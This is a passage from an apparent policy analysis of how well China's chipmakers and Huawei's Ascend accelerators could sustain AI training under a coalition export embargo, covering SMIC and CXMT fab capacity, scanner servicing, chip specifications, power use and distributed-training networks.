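Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also guesses that the Ascend 980 will have 384 GB of memory and about four times the speed of an H100. These assumptions produce its range of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for Huawei. Other forecasts put China's capacity at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would reduce the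 range to about 8 to 13 million if everything else stayed the same.

These forecasts assume that CXMT can keep expanding under roughly the current export controls. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still buy from Japanese suppliers leading equipment for making the copper channels, and a coalition that included Japan could end those sales.

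## Whether the fabs could keep running under a coalition embargo

An embargo would probably not shut down SMIC's advanced fabs within months. The United States stopped American toolmakers from servicing those fabs in 2022, and SMIC has since brought its N+3 process into production. But ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron still maintain their machines there, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. SMIC has never had to run its advanced lines without that maintenance. Memory production is more exposed, because CXMT has only begun to make HBM and needs more machines to expand.

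### What the fabs still buy abroad

A coalition could withhold these inputs:

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Already cut off? | What China could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners (DUV lithography machines) | ASML, Nikon | Partly; sales need export licenses | Installed machines, Chinese prototypes |
| Scanner parts and servicing | ASML; Cymer and Gigaphoton for light sources | Mostly not | Local engineers, independent repairers, Chinese light sources |
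| Etching and deposition machines | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | American ones | AMEC, Naura |
| Inspection machines | KLA | American ones | Installed machines, a few Chinese models |
| Photoresist | Japanese chemical companies | Mostly not | Short-lived stocks, Chinese resists |
| Memory-stacking machines | Japanese toolmakers | American ones | Naura and other Chinese toolmakers |
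| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | Yes, for Huawei | Huawei's own tools |

Chinese chipmakers have built up large stocks of machines. They bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022 (ARY News, *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*). The congressional investigation behind that figure, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. China provided 36 percent of ASML's revenue that year (Caixin Global, *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China*, 2025) but only about a fifth more recently (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026), a drop consistent with Chinese fabs having bought early.

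*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the journal American Affairs, estimates that SMIC has enough ASML scanners to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month. If China makes fewer than 20,000, as Nikkei reported, SMIC could lose 70 percent of those scanners before the loss reduced its output. It would have fewer scanners to spare if the essay is right that one SMIC fab probably reached 35,000 wafers a month in 2025.

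China has working alternatives to foreign etching and deposition tools. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs* reports that Chinese fabs now buy about 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers, up from 25 percent a year earlier. At mature nodes, Chinese companies supply 50 to 60 percent of etching machines, 20 to 30 percent of thin-film deposition machines, and less than 5 percent of lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* puts the lithography share at 18 percent, but also describes lithography as the weakest area. A coalition could slow Chinese toolmakers too, by withholding the foreign components they use in their machines.

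Chemicals are harder to stockpile. Photoresist typically keeps for months rather than years, and Japanese companies make most of the advanced grades. *Innovation under Pressure* lists photoresist among the priorities of China's main state chip fund, which suggests domestic versions do not yet meet the industry's needs. If Japan joined the embargo, a photoresist shortage could interrupt production before many machines broke down. Fabs would then have to switch to Chinese resists and accept more defects while they adjusted their processes.

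Design software is less urgent because it does not wear out. The United States has restricted software for designing advanced chips since 2022, and its trade blacklist prevents Huawei from buying the leading American tools. STEEL Team and colleagues point out that Huawei still designed several phone processors for N+2 and N+3. They think the limits of Chinese software may partly explain why the Kirin 9030 uses only one type of standard cell.

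### Why multipatterning increases the dependence

Many scanner parts wear out with use, so how long they last depends on the number of exposures. Suppose that a 7nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, and that a scanner can expose 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month. Each scanner then makes 120,000 exposures a month, and an output of 20,000 wafers a month requires:

20,000 × 40 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 7 scanners

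If EUV machines took on half of the exposures, four immersion scanners would be enough. Without EUV, each wafer wears the scanners' light sources more and needs more coats of photoresist. The extra deposition and etching steps in self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) also use up gases and wear out parts in other machines.

Multipatterning also requires scanners to stay accurate. A worn scanner might still print a chip's coarse upper wiring after it can no longer align the finest layers. SMIC could therefore move aging scanners to easier layers and replace them with better ones from its mature fabs. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* describes how Chinese companies have already used unlisted mature fabs to buy equipment and reassigned it within the group.

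### How long scanners run without ASML

Estimates of how long the fabs could keep running range from less than a year to several years, and none is based on a public test. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected machines to stop within a year. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that ending this service and tightening sales could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

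In *Lithography* (2024), an anonymous lithography specialist writing as Graphien was more optimistic about the machines. Immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part. The Netherlands was then expected to let ASML's licenses for parts expire at the end of 2024. Graphien thought the affected scanners would keep running until well into 2025 and perhaps longer, but that each would eventually become useless without parts.

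These estimates are easier to reconcile for a whole fleet than for one machine. If 50 scanners each needed a critical part once every two years, about two would stop each month. The fab could use working parts from stopped scanners to repair others, so output would fall more slowly than the number of breakdowns suggests. Output would fall faster if the same part kept failing in every machine.

Most of the engineers who service the fabs' equipment would stay. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire service staff in China, and ChinaTalk expects Chinese fabs to employ them directly if their companies leave. However, ASML sends specialists from abroad for some repairs. Parts are a bigger problem. An immersion scanner needs a new excimer laser, its source of 193 nm light, when the old one wears out. The authorized suppliers include Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be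 able to supply a replacement, and unauthorized vendors already make other parts from leaked designs.

Software is another weakness. Graphien suggests that ASML could send an update that limited a scanner's alignment accuracy to 2.5 nm. For a 20 nm gap, that would be an error of 12.5 percent, up from 8 percent for the older scanner described earlier. Fabs could disconnect their machines first, but TrendForce warns that independent repairers may struggle to replace the toolmakers' software and process settings.

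Some parts would still arrive through other countries. Russia has obtained parts for old ASML machines, mostly through China, according to a Dutch news report linked in a reader's comment on Graphien's article. China would need a similar intermediary. Regulators also find it hard to distinguish ordinary repairs from upgrades, especially when a third party does the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The coalition would also need help from countries outside its core membership. Zeiss, which makes the lenses for ASML's scanners, is German, and the wafer-bonding company EVG is Austrian.

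### What happened after American toolmakers left

YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, lost American support for its machines in October 2022. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that Lam Research stopped supplying and servicing its Chinese customers after new US controls. At the time, Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that YMTC would eventually have to cut or even stop production if its own staff could not repair the machines.

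YMTC kept producing chips, but its growth slowed. TechInsights found that progress faltered in late 2023 because YMTC could not get the deposition and etching machines it needed to expand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*. YMTC turned to Chinese toolmakers for machines and replacement parts, including the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers during processing. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that YMTC now has an advanced production line equipped entirely with Chinese tools.

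SMIC's advanced fabs went through a similar change when they lost the support of American companies. Those companies had held most of the market for deposition, etching and inspection machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. A shortage of inspection machines limited SMIC's yield, but the fabs kept running and moved to a denser process.

Both cases are evidence that a fab would not collapse within months of losing support for its etching, deposition or inspection machines. They are weaker evidence about lithography, because flash memory depends less on very fine patterning than SMIC's processors do, and Dutch and Japanese rules still allow companies to service machines in Chinese fabs. The United States also acted without a full coalition, so Chinese companies could replace some American machines with Japanese ones.

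### China's own lithography machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) announced a 28nm-class immersion scanner, the SSA800-10W, in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that SMEE delivered the first one to SMIC in the summer of 2025, about three years late. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* says that nobody has confirmed its use in production.

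SMIC is also testing a scanner from Yuliangsheng, a company half-owned by SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. This machine is also meant for 28nm chips, though its developers hope to reach 7nm with multipatterning. SMIC currently has enough ASML machines to print the critical layers of its 7nm chips without it. A less accurate Chinese scanner could still help during an embargo by printing easier layers.

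Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to mass-produce immersion scanners within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They used patents to compare China's progress with ASML's, and placed China about where ASML was in 2004. Patents are an indirect guide to whether a machine will work reliably in a fab. If UBS is right, some replacements could arrive before SMIC's existing scanners have all worn out, but they would also need to align patterns accurately enough for 7nm chips.

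Chinese EUV machines are further away. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light by firing lasers at tin, but that it was not ready for production. *Innovation under Pressure* describes this account as likely but notes that outside observers have seen no independent proof. A production machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, near-perfect masks and suitable photoresist, and Chinese companies have not yet shown they can build the machines that draw the most advanced masks.

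Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to help in the first years of an embargo that began soon. Reuters' reporting suggested China would not have an EUV machine for mass production before 2030, and Epoch AI expects advanced Chinese lithography machines after 2030. UBS expects no viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. *Innovation under Pressure* describes a best case in which a Huawei-led group makes limited numbers of chips below 5nm in 2027, but that case relies on unverified industry accounts.

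### The measures before Congress

McGuire (2025) argued in his congressional testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*, that Dutch and Japanese parts and servicing help advanced Chinese fabs keep their foreign machines running. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is meant to close this gap in export controls. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies' exports and servicing. The bill's definition of affected items includes foreign products with any American content.

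The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on April 22, according to TNW. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* relays a Reuters report that a later version still requires licenses for servicing but drops the presumption that officials will refuse them. Regular approvals would let ASML keep SMIC's scanners running. It is unclear which version Congress would pass.

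Lawmakers are trying to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add three export-control bills. But on December 8, IO+ reported that the MATCH Act might slip to 2027. Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and wanted changes first, and the Dutch trade minister was traveling to Washington to argue against it.

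Even if the act passed unchanged, Chinese fabs would have at least five months to buy parts before the United States imposed controls on its allies' companies. A coalition formed to pause AI could act faster if its members prepared their controls in secret, but long public negotiations would give the fabs a similar warning.

### What an embargo would do to output

Suppose the pessimists are right and SMIC's advanced output falls steadily from 20,000 wafers a month to zero over a year. It would still make:

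20,000 × 12 ÷ 2 = 120,000 wafers

At the yield in the earlier example, each wafer supplies the logic for 32 Ascend 950s, so those wafers would be enough for 3.8 million accelerators before packaging losses. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, they would still be enough for about 1.2 million, slightly more than the number of 950s Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The government would have to reserve SMIC's advanced lines for Ascend and accept a severe shortage of phone processors. Finished dies can also be stored until memory is available, as the TSMC dies were.

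A slower decline would leave a smaller but lasting supply. If usable capacity halved every year, SMIC could still make 2,500 wafers a month after three years, enough for 80,000 accelerators a month at the same yield. Worn machines and unfamiliar chemicals would probably lower the yield. Even so, a 50,000-chip cluster needs only about 1,600 good-quality wafers, which one scanner could expose in about half a month under the assumptions above. SMIC would spread the work over several machines, but it would not need to keep the whole fleet running.

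Memory gives a coalition more leverage. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, CXMT has had no access to American machines since January 2025 and relies on Chinese and Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI's forecast depends on CXMT more than tripling its HBM production by the end of 2028. If an embargo held CXMT at the 30,000 wafers a month expected for the end of 2026, with the same yield and the same share going to Huawei, Chinese HBM would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is roughly half of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2028, but still enough for 19 clusters of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. Chinese toolmakers could supply some of the machines for further growth.

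If CXMT's production instead fell steadily from 30,000 wafers a month to zero over a year, it would provide memory for about 480,000 of the 950DTs, or nearly ten clusters. The same decline from the lower average rate in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would provide enough for only about two clusters. Even two may be too many if the embargo began now, because CXMT has barely started producing HBM3E. The embargo would therefore do the most damage if it began before CXMT had installed the machines it needs and learned to run them.

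## Speed and power use of Ascend chips

Even if an outside state kept its fabs and memory plants running, it would have to train on chips that are slower than the coalition's and use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's B300 is about four and a half times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic, which matters most for training today. It is about seven times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth.

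### Specifications and dates

The table gives arithmetic speed in PFLOPS, or 10^15 operations per second. Link speed is how fast a chip can send data in one direction over its system's fastest network. Power figures cover the chip or card alone, except those marked "system", which also include a share of the power used by the ordinary processors and other equipment around it. A dash means the chip lacks the format or no reliable figure is available.

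| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.32 | – | – | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | up to 0.39 TB/s | 0.4 kW | Shipped, 2023 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | – | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 1.4 kW (system) | Shipped, 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | under 0.6 kW (slower version) | Shipped, early 2026 |
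| Ascend 950DT | 0.55 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 1.6 kW (system) | Shipped, September 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | – | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 1.1 TB/s | – | Planned, early 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | – | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | – | Planned, 2028 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 2.0 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 0.7 kW | Shipped, 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.1 kW | Shipped, 2025 |
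| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.4 kW | Shipped, 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | – | Second half of 2026 |

The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood compiled most of the Ascend figures from Huawei's white paper and keynotes. The memory figure for the 960DT comes from ServerNews, and the one for the 970 comes from Tom's Hardware. The 910B row is the least certain because it relies on an entry in an unofficial database, evokernel-specs' *昇腾 910B*. The Nvidia figures come mainly from Wccftech and the cloud provider Verda. The GB300, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72, is a faster version of the B300.

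The 950DT reached customers slightly ahead of schedule. Huawei first planned it for the fourth quarter of 2026, but TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) relayed a new plan to install it in Huawei's own cloud that summer. The Shanghai cluster of 950DTs opened in September. On September 30, Huawei Cloud began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters within China, according to TechNode.

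The chips in Huawei's listed products are weaker than the full 950DT it announced, which has 36 matrix cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* gives 58.8 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic for a cabinet of 64 chips. That is 0.92 PFLOPS per chip, which matches a version with 32 cores. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* gives 6.43 PFLOPS for eight chips, or 0.80 per chip, which matches a version with 28. Both products use the 96 GB memory option, as Epoch AI assumed in its supply model. Huawei could be using dies with faulty cores, which would fit the weak yields reported at SMIC, or it could have turned cores off to save power. The cabinets connect into systems of up to 1,024 chips, an eighth of the 8,192 that Huawei announced for this generation.

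Huawei has also moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, which affects one of the most pessimistic comparisons with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in rated speed per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on 35 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 PFLOPS for Huawei's 950. If the 960DT arrives on time with 4 PFLOPS, the ratio will be 8.75. Its speed and date are still only targets, and Huawei might launch the chip without being able to make it in large numbers. Even on Huawei's schedule, no Ascend chip will come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, until the 970 arrives four years later.

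### Why the same two chips give different ratios

Chips can store the numbers used in training in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the 950DT's speed. On the B300, going from 8 to 4 bits triples it, so the gap between the two chips is widest in 4-bit arithmetic:

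| | B300 | 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2.0 PFLOPS | 6.8 to 1 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.5 PFLOPS | 1.0 PFLOPS | 4.5 to 1 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 2.25 PFLOPS | 0.55 PFLOPS | 4.1 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 to 1 |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 144 GB | 2 to 1 |

The B300 is 4.9 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the 32-core, 96 GB version of the Ascend chip in Huawei's cabinet, and it has 3 times the memory capacity.

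The 8-bit ratio is the best guide for a lab that trains the way DeepSeek does. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format. The 950 series supports FP8, but the 910C does not and has to work in 16 bits. The 910C is about 40 percent faster than the 950DT in 16-bit arithmetic, but the 950DT is about 30 percent faster if the lab can train in 8 bits. The newer chip is therefore an improvement for 8-bit training, although McGuire took the 950's lower rating as a sign that SMIC was struggling.

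A chip's value in H100-equivalents also depends on the arithmetic used for the comparison. Epoch AI counts a 910C as about 0.8 H100s, based on 16-bit arithmetic, and a 950 as about 0.5, based on 8-bit arithmetic. In a training run that used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, a 910C would equal only about 0.4 H100s. Counting it that way would reduce Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 710,000.

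Some published ratios are too high because they compare one chip's "sparse" rating with another's "dense" rating. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero if the zeros fall in a fixed pattern, and the sparse rating applies only when they do. Training a large model normally requires dense arithmetic. Nvidia lists 720 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 GB300s, or 10 per chip, but that is the sparse rating, and the dense one is half that. Comparing 10 PFLOPS with the 950DT's dense rating would give a ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. Ratings can also depend on the task. Wccftech lists Rubin at 50 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic for running finished models but 35 for training.

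Even the right arithmetic rating only matters when arithmetic is the bottleneck. A simple model of a chip's speed is:

usable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

If a calculation does 1,000 8-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory, both chips can run at their peak, and the B300 is 4.5 times as fast. At 400 operations per byte, the 950DT still reaches its peak of 1 PFLOPS, but memory bandwidth limits the B300 to 3.2 PFLOPS. At 10 operations per byte, both chips spend most of their time waiting for data. The B300 then manages 0.08 PFLOPS and the 950DT 0.04, so the B300 is only twice as fast.

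Pre-training is mostly at the high end of this range and text generation at the low end. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation, so Ascends are at a smaller disadvantage there than in pre-training. Neither ratio includes the time chips lose to communication and failures.

### Why older-node chips use more electricity

Because switching energy depends on capacitance and the square of voltage, small differences between processes add up. If an older process had 20 percent more capacitance and needed 10 percent more voltage, each switch would take about 45 percent more energy:

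1.2 × 1.1² ≈ 1.45

A designer can recover some of this by running the chip more slowly at a lower voltage. Cutting the voltage by 10 percent saves 19 percent of the energy per switch, but a training run then needs more chips to finish in the same time. A state with plenty of electricity and little HBM would probably run each chip as fast as it could, despite the higher power use.

The manufacturing process explains only part of Huawei's disadvantage. TSMC makes the B300 on an improved version of its 5nm process, about one generation ahead of SMIC's N+3. That gap is unlikely to multiply energy use several times over, so the design of the chips and systems must matter too. A system with more chips also needs more supporting processors and network equipment. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 6,912 optical transceivers in Huawei's 384-chip system. Nvidia connects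 the 72 chips in its rack with copper cables, which need much less power.

Huawei has not published power figures for the 960 or 970. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on N+3, the same process as the 950, so most of the extra speed would have to come from more silicon. Power would then rise roughly in line with speed, unless Huawei also improved its circuits or lowered their voltage.

### Energy per operation

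Sixteen thousand Ascend 910Cs would fill about 42 CloudMatrix systems and draw about 23 megawatts, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. That is 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the rest of the system. A cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs draws about 100 kW, or 1.6 kW per chip, not counting any separate network cabinets. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the GB300 at 2.12 kW per chip, including its share of the supporting processors, network cards and cooling.

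An Ascend therefore uses less power than a GB300, but it also does far less work. Dividing power by rated speed gives the energy for each operation. For the 950DT cabinet in 8-bit arithmetic:

100,000 watts ÷ (58.8 × 10^15 operations per second) ≈ 1.7 × 10^-12 joules

One trillionth of a joule is a picojoule (pJ), so the cabinet needs about 1.7 pJ per operation. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

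| System | Power per chip | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 1.4 kW | 1.8 pJ | – |
| Atlas 950 cabinet (950DT) | 1.6 kW | 3.2 pJ | 1.7 pJ |
| Atlas 650E server (950DT, air-cooled) | 1.8 kW | 4.3 pJ | 2.3 pJ |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2.1 kW | 0.85 pJ | 0.42 pJ |

In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950DT cabinet uses four times as much energy per operation as the GB300. Huawei's 100 kW figure may be the cabinet's maximum draw rather than its typical use, in which case the real gap would be smaller.

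Patel, Nishball and Xie found that CloudMatrix used 2.5 times as much energy per 16-bit operation as Nvidia's previous rack, the GB200 NVL72. It drew 4.1 times as much power and did less than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic. This comparison is too favorable to Ascend chips to show how they would perform under an embargo. Many 910Cs contain TSMC dies, so it does not show how efficient SMIC's silicon is. It also leaves out Nvidia's option of training in 8 bits. A 910C working in 16 bits uses more than four times as much energy per operation as a GB300 working in 8.

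These figures hold only if every chip runs at its rated speed. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Ascends. If so, a 950DT cluster needs six to seven times as much electricity as a GB300 cluster for the same training run.

Their estimate for text generation is much more favorable to Huawei. They calculate that the GB300 generates text 2.9 to 3.3 times as fast as the 950DT and uses about the same energy per token. These estimates are consistent only if a 950DT draws about 0.7 kW, less than half of the 1.6 kW per chip in Huawei's figure for a full cabinet. At 1.6 kW, the 950DT would use a little over twice as much energy per token as the GB300. That penalty would still be smaller than in pre-training, and it would apply to much of the work in reinforcement learning.

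Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would widen the gap. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If training improved by that much, the 950DT would use more than 20 times as much energy per operation as Rubin. Vendors usually base such claims on favorable workloads, so the gain in training could be much smaller.

### Whether China has enough electricity

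Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that China can tolerate inefficient chips because it is short of silicon, not power. They write that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid. Coal has supplied most of the growth, but China also has the world's largest installed base of solar, wind and hydropower.

Current Ascend production supports their argument. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026 and each draws 1.6 kW, they will need 2.4 gigawatts in total. Running them all year would take about 21 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 3 percent of the growth in China's electricity use in 2024. China's National Energy Administration reported that use rose 6.8 percent that year, or more than 600 TWh, to about 9,850 TWh. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need only about 80 megawatts, plus power for its remaining network and cooling equipment.

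Electricity would become a serious constraint only at a scale that Huawei cannot reach. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents would take about 46 million 950DTs, and Huawei would run out of memory long before it made that many. Those chips would draw more than 70 gigawatts and use about 630 TWh a year, as much as the growth in China's electricity use in 2024.

The price of power also matters less than the price of chips. At an assumed industrial rate of 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for one 950DT would cost about $1,100, or 5 to 6 percent of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the chip. At 16 cents, it would cost about a tenth of the chip's price. But for each PFLOPS of 8-bit speed, electricity would cost about four times as much on the 950DT as on Nvidia's GB300, or about $1,200 a year compared with $300 at the 8-cent rate.

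Some places can be short of electricity even when the country as a whole has enough. A large cluster needs a grid connection and a steady supply at one site, while the output of solar and wind farms varies. But a training cluster does not have to be near its users, so the government can put it where power is available. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes dozens of data centers in the southwestern province of Guizhou, including Huawei's largest, as part of a government strategy. Electricity would also be much harder for a coalition to withhold than HBM or scanner parts, because China generates most of it from domestic coal.

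## Linking thousands of weaker chips for one training run

China has enough electricity for a large Ascend cluster, but thousands of chips can train one model only if they exchange results constantly. Huawei's networks handle this fairly well at moderate scale, and published Ascend runs have reached an MFU of 30 to 34 percent. Keeping a much larger cluster running is harder, because one failed chip can stop all the others.

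### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the cluster processes a batch of text, works out a correction (called a gradient) for every parameter, and applies the corrections. The next step has to start from the updated parameters, so no chip can run ahead of the others. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide both the text and the model across chips, often in four ways at once. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, compares the communication that each method needs.

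| Method | What it divides | What the chips send | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The text; each group of chips has its own copy of the model | Gradients | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results for every token | In every layer, forward and backward |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers, which form a series of stages | Results to the next stage, gradients to the previous one | Whenever a small part of the batch changes stage |
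| Expert parallelism | The experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens to their experts, and results back | In every layer with experts, forward and backward |

Chips can exchange gradients while they are still calculating, so data parallelism need not add much time. The communication in tensor parallelism is harder to overlap with calculation because the next calculation often needs the partial results. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a small group of chips that have fast links.

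Pipeline parallelism sends little data but leaves chips idle. Developers split the batch into microbatches, and the later stages have nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches them. The early stages then run out of work before the end. If every stage takes equally long, the idle share is:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (microbatches + stages − 1)

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, chips are idle for 15 ÷ 79, or 19 percent, of the time. Developers can cut this to 15 ÷ 143, or 10.5 percent, by giving each chip two smaller groups of layers, so that every microbatch passes through the pipeline twice. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's account of training a model with 718 billion parameters on Ascend chips, reports the same two percentages for its 16-stage pipeline.

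### Why weaker chips make this harder

A chip with less memory holds a smaller piece of the model, so developers may have to split each matrix across more chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports that a simple layout for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, had to split the matrices four ways to fit on Ascend 910C chips, which have two dies with 64 GB of memory each. If each chip's share of the text stays the same, the tensor traffic per chip is proportional to the number of chips in the group minus one, so a four-way split sends three times as much as a two-way split. Nvidia's fastest layout for a cut-down version of the same model used 247 GB on each GB300, more than the 96 or 144 GB on an Ascend 950DT.

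Adding chips also leaves each one with less work between exchanges, unless the batch grows too. When Fan and colleagues doubled a cluster from 6,144 to 12,288 GB300s without enlarging the batch, each chip slowed by 8 percent. When they enlarged the batch in proportion to the cluster, tripling the number of chips slowed each one by less than 2 percent. But developers cannot enlarge the batch forever, because beyond some size the extra text barely improves each correction. In the pipeline example, doubling the number of chips without enlarging the batch would leave each pipeline with 32 microbatches. Even with two groups of layers per chip, the idle share would rise from 10.5 percent back to 19 percent.

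A larger cluster is also more likely to contain a slow chip. In a test of an older method on 512 Nvidia GPUs, Fan and colleagues found that the GPUs spent 0.39 to 0.93 seconds per step waiting for one type of exchange. Nearly all the variation came from waiting for the last GPU in each group to start.

One advantage of slower chips is that they produce less data each second for the network to carry. The 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at a fifth of the GB300's speed but has a slightly faster link, so its link can carry more than five times as much data per operation. How much this helps depends on whether the network can match the link's speed between distant chips.

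### CloudMatrix, the SuperPoD and Nvidia's rack

Each server in CloudMatrix 384 holds eight Ascend 910Cs, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). *StrataCL* (2026) describes a second layer of switches that links 48 servers in 12 racks. Epoch AI counts 16 racks in total, so the other four probably hold switches. The network is non-blocking, which means any chip can send 0.4 TB/s to the others even when all of them send at once. A separate network joins one CloudMatrix to another, but the internal one is several times faster, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

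Nvidia's 72-chip rack is also non-blocking, at 0.9 TB/s per chip, but each chip has only 0.1 TB/s for data leaving the rack. CloudMatrix's links are less than half as fast as those inside Nvidia's rack, but they connect five times as many chips.

Expert parallelism shows why the size of the fast network matters. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 7,168 numbers represent each token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 14 KB. Each token goes to six experts in each of 61 layers, and the data travels there and back in both the forward and backward passes:

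14.3 KB × 6 experts × 4 trips × 61 layers ≈ 21 MB per token

At the speed Fan and colleagues measured on the cut-down model, a GB300 would process about 3,200 tokens of the full model per second and send about 67 GB/s. That would use two-thirds of its bandwidth to other racks but only 7 or 8 percent of its bandwidth within the rack, so Nvidia's engineers place each group of experts within one rack. At the best speed in *SLAI T-Rex*, a 910C would process about 900 tokens per second and send 19 GB/s, or 5 percent of its CloudMatrix bandwidth. A lab could spread the experts over all 384 chips so that each chip holds fewer of them.

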